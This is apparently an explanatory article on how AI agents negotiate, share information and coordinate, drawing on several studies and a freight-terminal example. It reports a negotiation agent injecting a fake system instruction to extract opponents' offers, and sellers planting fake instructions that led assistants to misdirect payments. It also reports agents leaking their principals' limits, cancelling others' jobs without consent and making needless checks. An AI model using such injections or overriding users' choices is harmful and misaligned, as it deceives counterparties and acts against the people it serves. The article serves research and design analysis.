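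The prompts gave the agents the payoff formulas and both sides' discount factors, but no advice on strategy. Liang and Xu tested nine models, one from each of three strength tiers at OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in 9,840 negotiations. They compared the results with an equilibrium in which each side updates its beliefs about the other based on the offers it sees. In this equilibrium, a buyer who moves first should reveal its demand through its offer and settle in the first round. A seller who moves first should make an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A low-demand buyer would refuse it and propose a smaller order in the second round. Negotiations in this equilibrium last 1.25 rounds on average.

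In 2,160 games between copies of the same model, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average. This was partly because sellers who went first proposed about 60 units, which is halfway between the two levels of demand and suits neither kind of buyer. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and realised more of the surplus (98.9% against 91.0%).

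As a stress test, Liang and Xu discounted the gains for delay. The agents then realised only 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium, and the strongest tier lost its lead over the weakest. A round between language models takes seconds, so the delay may barely affect a real company unless a manager has to approve each offer.

Some agents agreed to contracts that lost money, although the prompt told them to refuse. This happened in 19.2% of the weakest tier's games, 0.6% of the middle tier's and none of the strongest tier's. Nearly all the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that do not reason at length before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third model in the weakest tier, does reason at length and had a rate of 2.9%. Buyers made these mistakes more often than sellers, probably because a seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs,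 while a buyer has to estimate its sales. The strongest models did make three money-losing deals in 1,440 games against other providers' models, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

A program outside the model can catch many of these mistakes by checking each contract before it binds anyone. It would also catch simpler failures, such as the one described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, where an agent bought an iPhone for $900 although the buyer had set a budget of $500.

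### Who gets the surplus

When each model played against a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Liang and Xu then paired the strongest models from different providers. The table shows the buyer's average share for every pairing, including each model against itself.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
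|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro** | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in the mixed pairings, where it averaged 67% as a buyer. But half of its games as a buyer in those pairings were against Qwen3-Max, which kept the smallest share of the three sellers against every buyer. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max got the largest share of the three models against every seller, though some of the margins are small. A company that chose one model for both purchasing and sales could easily be making a mistake in one of them.

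Liang and Xu do not know what causes these differences. Training data, safety training and how developers reward answers could all contribute. The pattern across providers persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language is not the whole explanation. Language did matter for some models, though. For example, in games between copies of GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% when messages were removed.

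Patience moved the split in the direction Rubinstein predicted, but by less than he predicted. With a discount factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus is about 13%, but buyers got 40%. With the two factors reversed, the equilibrium share is about 91%, and buyers got 71%. In these extreme cases, all nine models split the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium does.

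Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on the division, accounting for 90% of the variation that their analysis explained. But the analysis covered only four factors, which did not include provider, and together they explained about 15% of all the variation in the buyer's share. Most of the variation between negotiations therefore came from something else, including chance.

### Patience as a setting

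An assistant's prompt sets how patiently it bargains, whereas a person in a hurry can't set the hurry aside. Alder can therefore be desperate for the slot and still send an assistant that bargains as if it had all week. Liang and Xu separated the principal's real cost of delay from the discount factor in the agent's instructions and tested whether the two should match.

They gave one side a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, kept the other side's at 0.9, and calculated the results using the principal's true discount factor. For a seller whose true discount factor was 0.9, the honest setting worked best on average with all nine models. For a buyer whose true discount factor was also 0.9, five of the nine models did better with a lower setting. This is odd because more patience always helps in Rubinstein's formula. One possible reason is that the less patient buyers settled sooner.

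When the true discount factor was 0.7, so that delay sharply reduced a deal's value, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if the prompt exaggerated their patience. But Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the outcomes, which tends to overstate the gain a principal would get next time. Both agents' prompts also stated both discount factors, and neither agent had a reason to doubt them. In a real negotiation, Birch's assistant would have only the word of Alder's assistant about Alder's patience. Like the volume bonus in strategic delegation, a false patience setting has its full effect only if the other side learns of it and believes it. Otherwise, it can still make Alder's own assistant slower to accept an offer.

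### A market where the losers did not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published in April 2026, tested how much a stronger model helps the people it represents. In December 2025 the researchers recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated on Slack without consulting them. The goods were real and included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

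The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market counted, and the participants did not know which until the end. In that market, where everyone had Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

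In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, the weaker model. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than Haiku did, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Some of the average gap may reflect which deals each model found, since the researchers could randomly assign the models but not the deals.

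Stanford HAI reports a smaller effect from an earlier study of simulated retail negotiations, in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more. The $2.45 difference in *Project Deal* is about 12% of the average price. Secondhand goods have no fixed price, which may let a good negotiator move the price further.

Afterwards, the participants rated their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could easily arise by chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus.

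Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Anthropic's later *Project Swap* had a similar result.

### When the stronger model wins

*Project Deal* suggests that a principal should get the strongest model available, while Liang and Xu found that provider and role can matter more than strength. These results can be reconciled. *Project Deal* compared two models from one provider, and Liang and Xu also found that the stronger model won when both came from the same provider. GPT-5.2 gave up only 35% of the surplus when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and got 52% when it bought from it. The exceptions came from pairings across providers, where all three models were already strong and differences in bargaining habits could affect the outcome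 more.

A larger tournament supports this reading, though with older models. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models bargain over 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in 15,000 negotiations overall. OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus in both roles, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in both. Each also beat the weaker model from its own provider. The rankings of the other three depended on the role. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was third as a buyer and last as a seller.

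The setting is close to Myerson and Satterthwaite's. Each agent knew the most it could pay or the least it could accept, but not the other side's limit. For 400 of the products, some price suited both sides, and for 200, no such price existed. The models closed between 86% and 98% of the mutually acceptable deals, depending on the model and its role. These figures are consistent with the theorem, which rules out a perfect result but does not put the limit at 84% for every range of values. The theorem also applies only to parties in equilibrium. Models that give way more readily than their principals' interests require can close more deals than rational bargainers would, but any principal could then gain by switching to a tougher assistant.

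o3 lost few deals by bargaining hard. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then made larger concessions in each round. It took 77% of the surplus and closed 96% of the good deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and did worst on both measures, with 24% of the surplus and 86% of the deals. In the sealed-bid auction, a party that demands more always loses some deals because it cannot revise its price, whereas an agent with ten rounds can start high and come down.

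For some products, any agreement would make at least one side break its limit. When o3 was the buyer of these products, the seller accepted a loss in 5% of negotiations. With GPT-4.1 as the seller, the figure was 11.5%. No other buyer got sellers to accept a loss more than 0.4% of the time. An assistant that looks safe against mild opponents may therefore break its limit against a tougher one.

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two small open models to bargain better. Imitating examples from a stronger model roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the number of deals but reduced their share of the surplus somewhat. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

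### Warm and ruthless negotiators

Instructions mattered more in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition of over 180,000 negotiations (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025, later published in *PNAS*). People from more than 40 countries wrote the prompts, and their agents negotiated deals ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues.

Agents with warm, friendly prompts did better on every main measure, including the number of deals and the value they produced. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it that only winning mattered, but its opponents walked away so often that it struggled to claim much value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal,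 and it did well for both itself and its opponents.

These results can be reconciled with o3's success because the ruthless agent drove opponents away, while o3 opened high and then conceded. An agent can open with an extreme price and still be polite. The competition shows only that warmth and good results went together, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. All the negotiations were also single encounters, so no agent had to deal again with an opponent it had pressed for concessions.

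The prompt for the overall winner, "NegoMate", made it analyse its role, rank the issues and set a walk-away point before every negotiation, and keep this analysis from its opponent. Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, from opening to final, with an assurance that it would not see the answers. It then used those answers to bargain. This worked well for claiming value, but *Advancing AI Negotiations* reports that the agent ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction, which hurt its overall score.

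## How messages between assistants fail

Messages between assistants can fail even when neither side has a reason to withhold information. In bargaining, each assistant has good reason to keep some facts to itself, but most messages at a freight terminal concern routine matters, such as a late truck or a crew that is one person short, and everyone is usually better off when these messages get through.

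### One word, two meanings

Suppose the shipper's assistant asks Alder's assistant to deliver a load of yoghurt, using a form that both companies share. The "deadline" field contains 9:00, and the "waiting charges" field contains "authorised". A van leaves for the supermarkets at nine, so the shipper means that the yoghurt must be off the truck by then. In Alder's system, a deadline is the latest time a truck may reach the dock. Alder's assistant books the nine o'clock slot and replies that it can meet the deadline. The shipper's assistant marks the request as complete.

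The truck arrives at eight and waits an hour, and the van leaves without the yoghurt. Alder bills the shipper for the wait because it takes "authorised" to mean that the shipper has agreed to pay. The shipper uses the word to mean only that a manager may consider such a charge. Both assistants filled in the form correctly, and both companies logged the booking as successful.

Reid and colleagues call the cause *semantic divergence* and describe the result as a silent failure, since each agent acts on its own reading without any sign of a problem. A shared form is of limited help because software can check that a deadline is a valid time, but not what has to happen by then. An assistant could easily ask for clarification, but it will do so only if the message looks ambiguous, which "deadline: 9:00" does not.

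The study recommends that companies agree on what important terms mean and test their agents together. The companies should also agree in advance how to resolve disputes, because otherwise each can claim, with some justification, that its own agent did nothing wrong. The study gives no figures for how often these failures happen, and silent failures are hard to count.

### Facts that never reach the others

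Suppose four assistants must choose whether the terminal moves a day's trucks to Tuesday or Wednesday. They all know that Tuesday has quieter roads and lower fees. Each also knows one reason against Tuesday that the others don't: Alder's driver will have no working hours left, the warehouse will be short of staff, the shipper's goods won't be ready, and the operator plans to repair the crane. Each assistant sees two reasons for Tuesday and one against, so if they voted immediately, all four would choose Tuesday. If they pooled what they knew, they would see four reasons against it.

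Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985 as a test of human groups, and people do badly at it. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication among AI agents, cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups spent much more time on facts everybody knew than on facts only one member knew.

Anthropic gave the same kind of problem to groups of four agents, which discussed two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. In 400 episodes per model, groups using Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, while groups using the other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes about 31% of the time, so groups using some of these models did worse than chance.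 The facts they shared favored the worse option, and discussion did too little to correct this.

A similar loss appears in problems built from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified a minimal set of facts needed to solve each problem, and gave the whole set to one model or divided it among a team. Across eight models, dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. It fell another 19.9 points when the team members had to find their facts in longer documents. Part of the difficulty, then, is recognising which facts matter. Alder's assistant, for example, may have the driver's hours on file without connecting them to a discussion about road traffic.

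Assistants can also miss information by asking narrow questions. In *TeamGym*'s finance problems, a coordinator asked one participant at a time for specific information. This worked especially badly when one participant held nearly all the facts, because a narrow question drew out only some of them. Broader questions reduced the loss. In a set of legal problems, raising the limit on message length from 32 to 128 tokens (very roughly, from 25 to 100 words) increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but doubling it again brought no further gain.

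Telling every assistant to share everything would create a different problem, because messages without necessary facts can make the final decision less accurate. In some of the tax problems, one participant held all but one of the necessary facts, while others held none but had background documents to write about. The final decision was right 21.2% of the time when everyone's messages were included. When the researchers deleted the messages from participants without any necessary facts, this rose to 68.9%, even though the deciding model received the same useful evidence both times.

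All these teams had a common goal, but at the terminal, the warehouse might prefer not to mention that it is short-staffed, so the losses there could be larger.

### When an assistant goes along with the majority

An assistant can also have the right answer and not state it. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran hidden-profile discussions with nine language models. In each round they recorded the answer each agent gave the group, and separately asked it for an answer no other agent would see.

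They used three rates to predict when a group can overcome a wrong majority. The withholding rate, *c*, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer. The internalisation rate, *a*, is how often such an agent's private answer changes to match the majority's. The net correction rate, γ, measures how far visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, minus the moves away from it.

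Suppose only a few agents are right. Each round, they gain support in proportion to (1 − *c*)γ, because only disagreement that others can see is persuasive. They lose support in proportion to *ca*, as agents that went along with the majority come to give its answer in private too. The minority grows if the first quantity is larger, which means that

*c* < γ/(γ + *a*)

For example, if γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is 0.6/1.1, so a group will stay wrong if its agents hide their disagreement more than about 55% of the time.

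In the experiments, discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit, as the formula predicts. Telling agents not to withhold disagreement made discussion more useful, while telling them to value cohesion made it less useful. Surprisingly, switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning also helped. Reasoning models disagreed openly more often, but they also switched their private answers to the majority's more readily. They tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that didn't.

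This may not conflict with Anthropic's finding that more capable models did better, because Mansuri and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning, not a weaker model with a stronger one. Their setup also limited agents to posting a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so an agent had little chance to use any skill at arguing.

### How much an interested party can credibly say

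A message to the warehouse may also be false. Economists use *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send, commit nobody to anything and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such messages can still be informative, but that the sender can credibly indicate only a range containing the truth, not the exact value.

Suppose Alder's truck is late, and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 minutes. Only Alder knows the delay. The warehouse wants to keep a crew waiting for exactly that long, while Alder wants it to stay 12 minutes longer, to be safe. For each side, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual wait and the one it wants.

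An exact report wouldn't be credible. If the warehouse believed whatever number it received, Alder's assistant would report a 20-minute delay as 32. Once the warehouse learned to subtract 12, Alder's assistant would do better by adding 24, and so on.

Two vague messages do work, one for a delay under 26 minutes and one for anything longer. The warehouse keeps the crew for the middle of the range it is told, which is 13 minutes after the first message and 63 after the second. If the delay is exactly 26 minutes, Alder would like the crew to wait 38, which is 25 minutes away from either result, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers the 13-minute wait if the delay is shorter and the 63-minute wait if it is longer. Alder's assistant therefore has no reason to lie, but the warehouse learns only whether the delay is under 26 minutes.

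More messages become credible as the two sides' interests get closer. Let *b* be the extra time Alder wants, as a fraction of the longest possible delay. Each range must be 4*b* longer than the one before it. The maximum number of ranges is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. If Alder wants 25 extra minutes or more, only one range is possible, and the messages convey nothing.

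Language models reveal much more than this. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight models in the position of Alder's assistant and collected 39,569 messages. The table converts the paper's settings to the truck example. The last two columns show how much of the available information the messages conveyed, where 0% is nothing and 100% is enough to place the delay within the right five minutes. The averages leave out one model that often didn't follow the required format.

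| Extra time the sender wants | Credible ranges | Information conveyed in theory | Information conveyed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 4 minutes | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 8 minutes | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 12 minutes | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models usually added the bias to the true value, so with a 12-minute bias they reported a 20-minute delay as 32 minutes. It made little difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or told them to maximise their own payoff. If the warehouse knows the bias, it can subtract it to find the true delay. Otherwise, it will keep its crew too long.

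Relying on this openness would be risky. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory allowed, the reasoning models stated a correct range in 20–99% of their messages, depending on the model and setting. These models could follow the strategic approach but seldom did so unprompted. A carrier might therefore make its assistant much less informative by adding a sentence to its prompt.

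### Liars and persuasive sellers

A listener can compare reports from several parties that know about the same events. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts whose information partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

As the dishonest scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while Claude's Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The researchers compared each model with two simple programs, one that trusted every scout and one that excluded a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models behaved more like the second program. But a carrier that lies only once, about an expensive load, would be harder to catch than a scout that lies at a steady rate, because the listener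 has fewer chances to notice.

Sellers' claims about themselves can be hard for a customer's assistant to compare. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' assistants dealt with assistants for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses used false awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors or text posing as instructions to the customer's assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the strongest fake instructions misled Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

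Every model chose the first offer it received 60–100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but it rewards businesses for replying quickly rather than for charging less. It may also help explain why customers generally did worse when a search returned more businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

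Later work partly confirms the results on manipulation. The scout test suggests that the strongest models have become better at discounting false reports, but many smaller models remain easy to mislead. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the other side's messages contained planted instructions, the models obeyed them in 5–57% of episodes. No one seems to have published a repeat of the first-offer test with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether current assistants share that preference.

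### Telling the other side too much

Alder's assistant should tell the warehouse that the truck will be 20 minutes late. It should probably not add that Alder faces a $400 penalty for missing the slot, just as it would not tell Birch what a slot is worth to Alder. An assistant has to decide which facts the other party needs and which facts that party could use against the assistant's own side.

Liu's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, measures the harm from such a disclosure. An agent negotiates for a person over matters such as a refund, a medical bill or a deposit. It has information on the worst terms the person would accept and which offers need the person's approval, along with some private facts and documents. The test runs each of 252 situations against seven styles of opponent, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. Some opponents falsely claim urgency, for example, and others probe for private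 information.

The opponent is a program with fixed rules. If the agent reveals the person's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and doesn't improve on it. Liu could therefore replay a negotiation with one extra sentence and measure how that sentence changed the result. A simple rule-following agent obtained 70% of the available surplus on average. When it also stated the person's limit, it obtained none.

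The language models often disclosed their limit, the lowest deal they were allowed to accept. In one negotiation, Gemma-4-26B asked an internet provider for $165 in compensation but threatened a formal complaint if the provider offered less than $145. The provider paid $145. The 17 models disclosed the limit in 2–80% of episodes, depending on the model. They generally respected the limit, and all but one disclosed it more often than they accepted a deal below it.

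An episode counted as a full success only if the agent reached the correct outcome without accepting too little, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret. The models fully succeeded in 6–75% of episodes, and the rule-following agent in 92%. Of the deals the models made, 48% involved at least one of these breaches, all of which a company would miss if it counted only completed deals.

These figures may not apply to the strongest assistants. Liu tested no frontier models from the leading companies, and ran the open models with reasoning switched off or set low. The scripted opponent was also harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. On the other hand, the test counted only explicit disclosures, and an assistant can also reveal roughly where its limit is by making smaller and smaller concessions as it gets close.

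*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents PrincipalBench, another recent test, in which a language model plays the opponent and applies social pressure. According to Liu, Li and Shi found that prompts and further training could reduce leaks but also made agents refuse more. Similarly, when Liu gave PrincipalBench's instructions to Qwen3.5-9B, the model committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. A software guard that blocked unapproved agreements did nothing to stop leaks, because it didn't read the messages.

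### Why general suspicion does not help

Suppose three assistants report that the crane is working and one reports that it is broken. The lone report may be a lie from a carrier that wants others to give up their slots, or it may come from the only party that has seen the crane. An assistant that becomes less trusting in general will ignore the warning in both cases, so it avoids being deceived by the liar but misses a real fault. If it becomes more trusting, it believes both the honest witness and the liar. Anthropic's researchers draw the same conclusion from their two tests, and note that courts discount testimony from interested parties while still protecting a lone witness.

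The warehouse needs a different level of trust for each source. Suppose acting on a true warning saves it $100 and acting on a false one costs it $50. It should then act on a warning that is more than one-third likely to be true. If Cedar's warnings are true 80% of the time and Birch's 20%, the warehouse should act on Cedar's and ignore Birch's. An assistant that trusts both equally will either act on Birch's warnings or ignore Cedar's.

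A track record can supply these estimates. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) presents a method for agents to judge their peers by past dealings, which makes them harder to deceive. It also warns that agents may rely too heavily on a peer that was once dependable and later fails. Reid and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which an agent deals honestly until the stakes are high and then cheats. A poor record also does little to deter cheating if the agent can return under a new name.

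The warehouse could instead check the crane. Checking is worthwhile only if the result might change the decision and the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on this kind of judgement in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. The rules were fully specified, so they could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 314 scenarios. The other six models did so in 57–82% of scenarios, and all of them tended to choose checks that weren't worth the cost. In 17 scenarios, no available check could improve the later decisions, but Claude Sonnet 5 chose to check in 15 of them.

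The partners in these scenarios mostly made honest mistakes, so the results are weaker evidence of how well models would check a party that has a reason to lie. Such checks would be less work for the warehouse if the operator kept a shared log of arrivals and repairs, and fewer would be needed if the booking rules rewarded honest reports.

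## Conflicts over shared orders, budgets and code

When two assistants change the same record at the same time, one can overwrite the other's change, even if their messages are honest. Suppose the shipper's assistant and the warehouse's assistant can both edit an order for 20 pallets. The shipper wants to add five pallets for a promotion, and the warehouse needs to remove four damaged ones. Both assistants read the quantity as 20. The shipper's assistant changes it to 25, and a moment later the warehouse's assistant changes it to 16. The order should now be for 21 pallets, but it is for 16, and neither assistant gets an error message.

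Database engineers call it a *lost update* when one write silently overwrites another. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a small test in which four agents wrote to the same entry at once and the last write won. The agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

An agent acts on a *stale read* when it relies on information that was true when it looked but has since changed. People make this mistake too, but language models are more exposed to it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model's reasoning takes seconds or minutes, while the action that follows takes milliseconds, so other agents can change a file several times while the model is reasoning. In their main example, one coding agent writes a feature that uses an existing function while another agent renames that function. Both agents do their own jobs correctly, but the program breaks because the new feature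 still uses the old name.

### Two correct jobs and one wrong result

Giving each assistant its own files prevents lost updates but not stale reads. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a live cluster of servers. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to make a trial copy of one of them, geo, using whatever version geo was running. The copy would later handle a small share of real traffic.

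| Time in seconds | What happens | What the agent now believes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update leaves geo and two other services on the bad version | |
| Before 4.5 | A lists the services | Three services need repair |
| 4.5 | B looks up geo's version | This is the version to copy |
| 6.1 | B creates the trial copy, with the bad version | The copy matches geo |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three services on its list | The incident is over |

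Both agents reported success. A's final check showed the new copy, but A judged it outside its task. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had finished first, A would have found the copy and repaired it too. The copy was left unrepaired only because the two jobs overlapped, even though the agents never changed the same thing.

Agents can also avoid clashes by hardly working together. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files, but they often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work.

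The agents in each swarm shared a goal, so divided loyalties cannot explain these losses. *CooperBench* (2026) similarly reports that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. Some problems in a shared system would therefore remain even if all the principals wanted the same thing.

### When each assistant waits for another

Suppose unloading a heavy truck requires both a dock slot and the terminal's crane. Alder's assistant has reserved the slot and is waiting for the crane, while Birch's assistant has reserved the crane and is waiting for the slot. Neither will release what it has, so neither truck can be unloaded. This is a *deadlock*, and a rule that everyone must reserve the slot before the crane prevents it, because Birch's assistant could then never hold the crane while waiting for a slot.

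The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed this problem as a puzzle about philosophers at a round table. There is one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the puzzle to groups of five agents running the same model. When the agents acted simultaneously and could not communicate, they deadlocked in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13%. Random choice did better because identical models tend to reach for the fork on the same side at the same moment.

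With Gemini, one round of messages before each move barely helped, and the group still deadlocked 87% of the time. Three rounds eliminated deadlock in all 20 episodes, probably because the agents then had time to respond to each other's plans. A prompt that told alternate philosophers to start with opposite forks worked equally well without any messages. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better without help. But the rule takes only a paragraph to state and doesn't depend on how well the agents negotiate.

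### What telephone engineers called feature interaction

Telephone engineers met a similar problem decades before language models. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call reaches a busy line, so that the subscriber can answer it. Call forwarding can send calls for a busy line to another number. Each works well alone, but when a subscriber has both and a second call arrives, the exchange can apply only one. Engineers call it *feature interaction* when combining two features changes how one or both behave.

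The problem is harder when the features serve different people. Suppose a parent blocks calls from the family phone to a number, and a child calls a friend whose phone forwards to that number. If the exchange checks only the number the child dialled, the call goes through and the parent's block fails. If it checks the final destination, the friend's forwarding fails. Neither feature has a fault to fix, so someone has to decide which subscriber gets what they asked for.

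A telephone company can make that decision in advance, because it knows which features it sells and can give one priority over another. The operator of a freight terminal knows less, because the carriers write their own assistants' instructions, may change them every morning, and don't show them to anyone else.

### One assistant for each user, or one for everyone

Paliskara and colleagues, in work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, measured how much a group loses when each user has a separate assistant instead of sharing one coordinator. They built 77 scenarios in which users' requests conflicted over a limited resource but left room for sensible compromises. Of these, 74 make up the MAMUBench benchmark. The other three involve a *merge queue*, the line in which changes wait to enter a program's shared code.

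The researchers tested two to five models in each environment. The five models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the Sol and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The table shows average results for the two Claude models, which were tested in all four environments. The separate assistants could send each other messages.

| What the users share | Measure of success | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate |
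|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget (4–16 researchers) | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Test machines before a software release (4 programmers) | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar (17–52 callers) | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
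| A group meal or trip (4–16 people) | One person's special request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

In the clinic, the gap between the separate assistants and the coordinator depended on how the information arrived. When each patient explained everything in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's separate assistants succeeded 93% of the time and its coordinator 97%. When the facts came in over several calls (for example, if a daughter mentioned her father's new medicine while asking about her own inhaler), the separate assistants succeeded 57% of the time and the coordinator 93%.

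Messages were essential in some settings. Without them, the assistants sharing a computing budget achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, however, Opus 5's assistants had a higher success rate without messages (81%) than with them (70%) on the same episodes. They could still read shared patient notes, and may have spent less time consulting one another and more time booking.

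The comparison favours the coordinator in some ways. The coordinator receives all the requests at once, and no user has a reason to hide anything from it. The researchers also screened the clinic scenarios to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle them. The results therefore apply better to colleagues who share a calendar than to rival carriers.

### How the separate assistants failed

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens of model output, but the budget covers only 100 million. Nadia's jobs provide evidence for a Monday meeting where executives will decide whether to go ahead with a launch. Rosa's jobs need 90 million tokens, and she says Friday would be fine. All the jobs start automatically, so if nobody stops Rosa's, the budget goes to work that may never finish.

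Stopping a job is easy, but few assistants in large teams took any action. As teams grew from four to sixteen assistants, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams also scored lower, and their spending on unfinished jobs accounted for much of the difference. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no assistant took responsibility for setting priorities.

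The GPT and Qwen assistants went to the other extreme, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Within the same scenario, teams usually scored higher in episodes with this interference than in those without it. Cancelling Rosa's job helps the group, and she has said she can wait, but an assistant that cancels jobs freely will eventually cancel one whose owner can't wait.

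In the clinic, the assistants were often too reluctant to displace a routine appointment. When Opus 5 missed an urgent patient's deadline, it had usually booked the patient for a later day. Sonnet 5 more often offered a place on the waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. Missing information explains only part of these failures. In the scenarios with scattered facts, one assistant had all the relevant facts by the end for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 failed.

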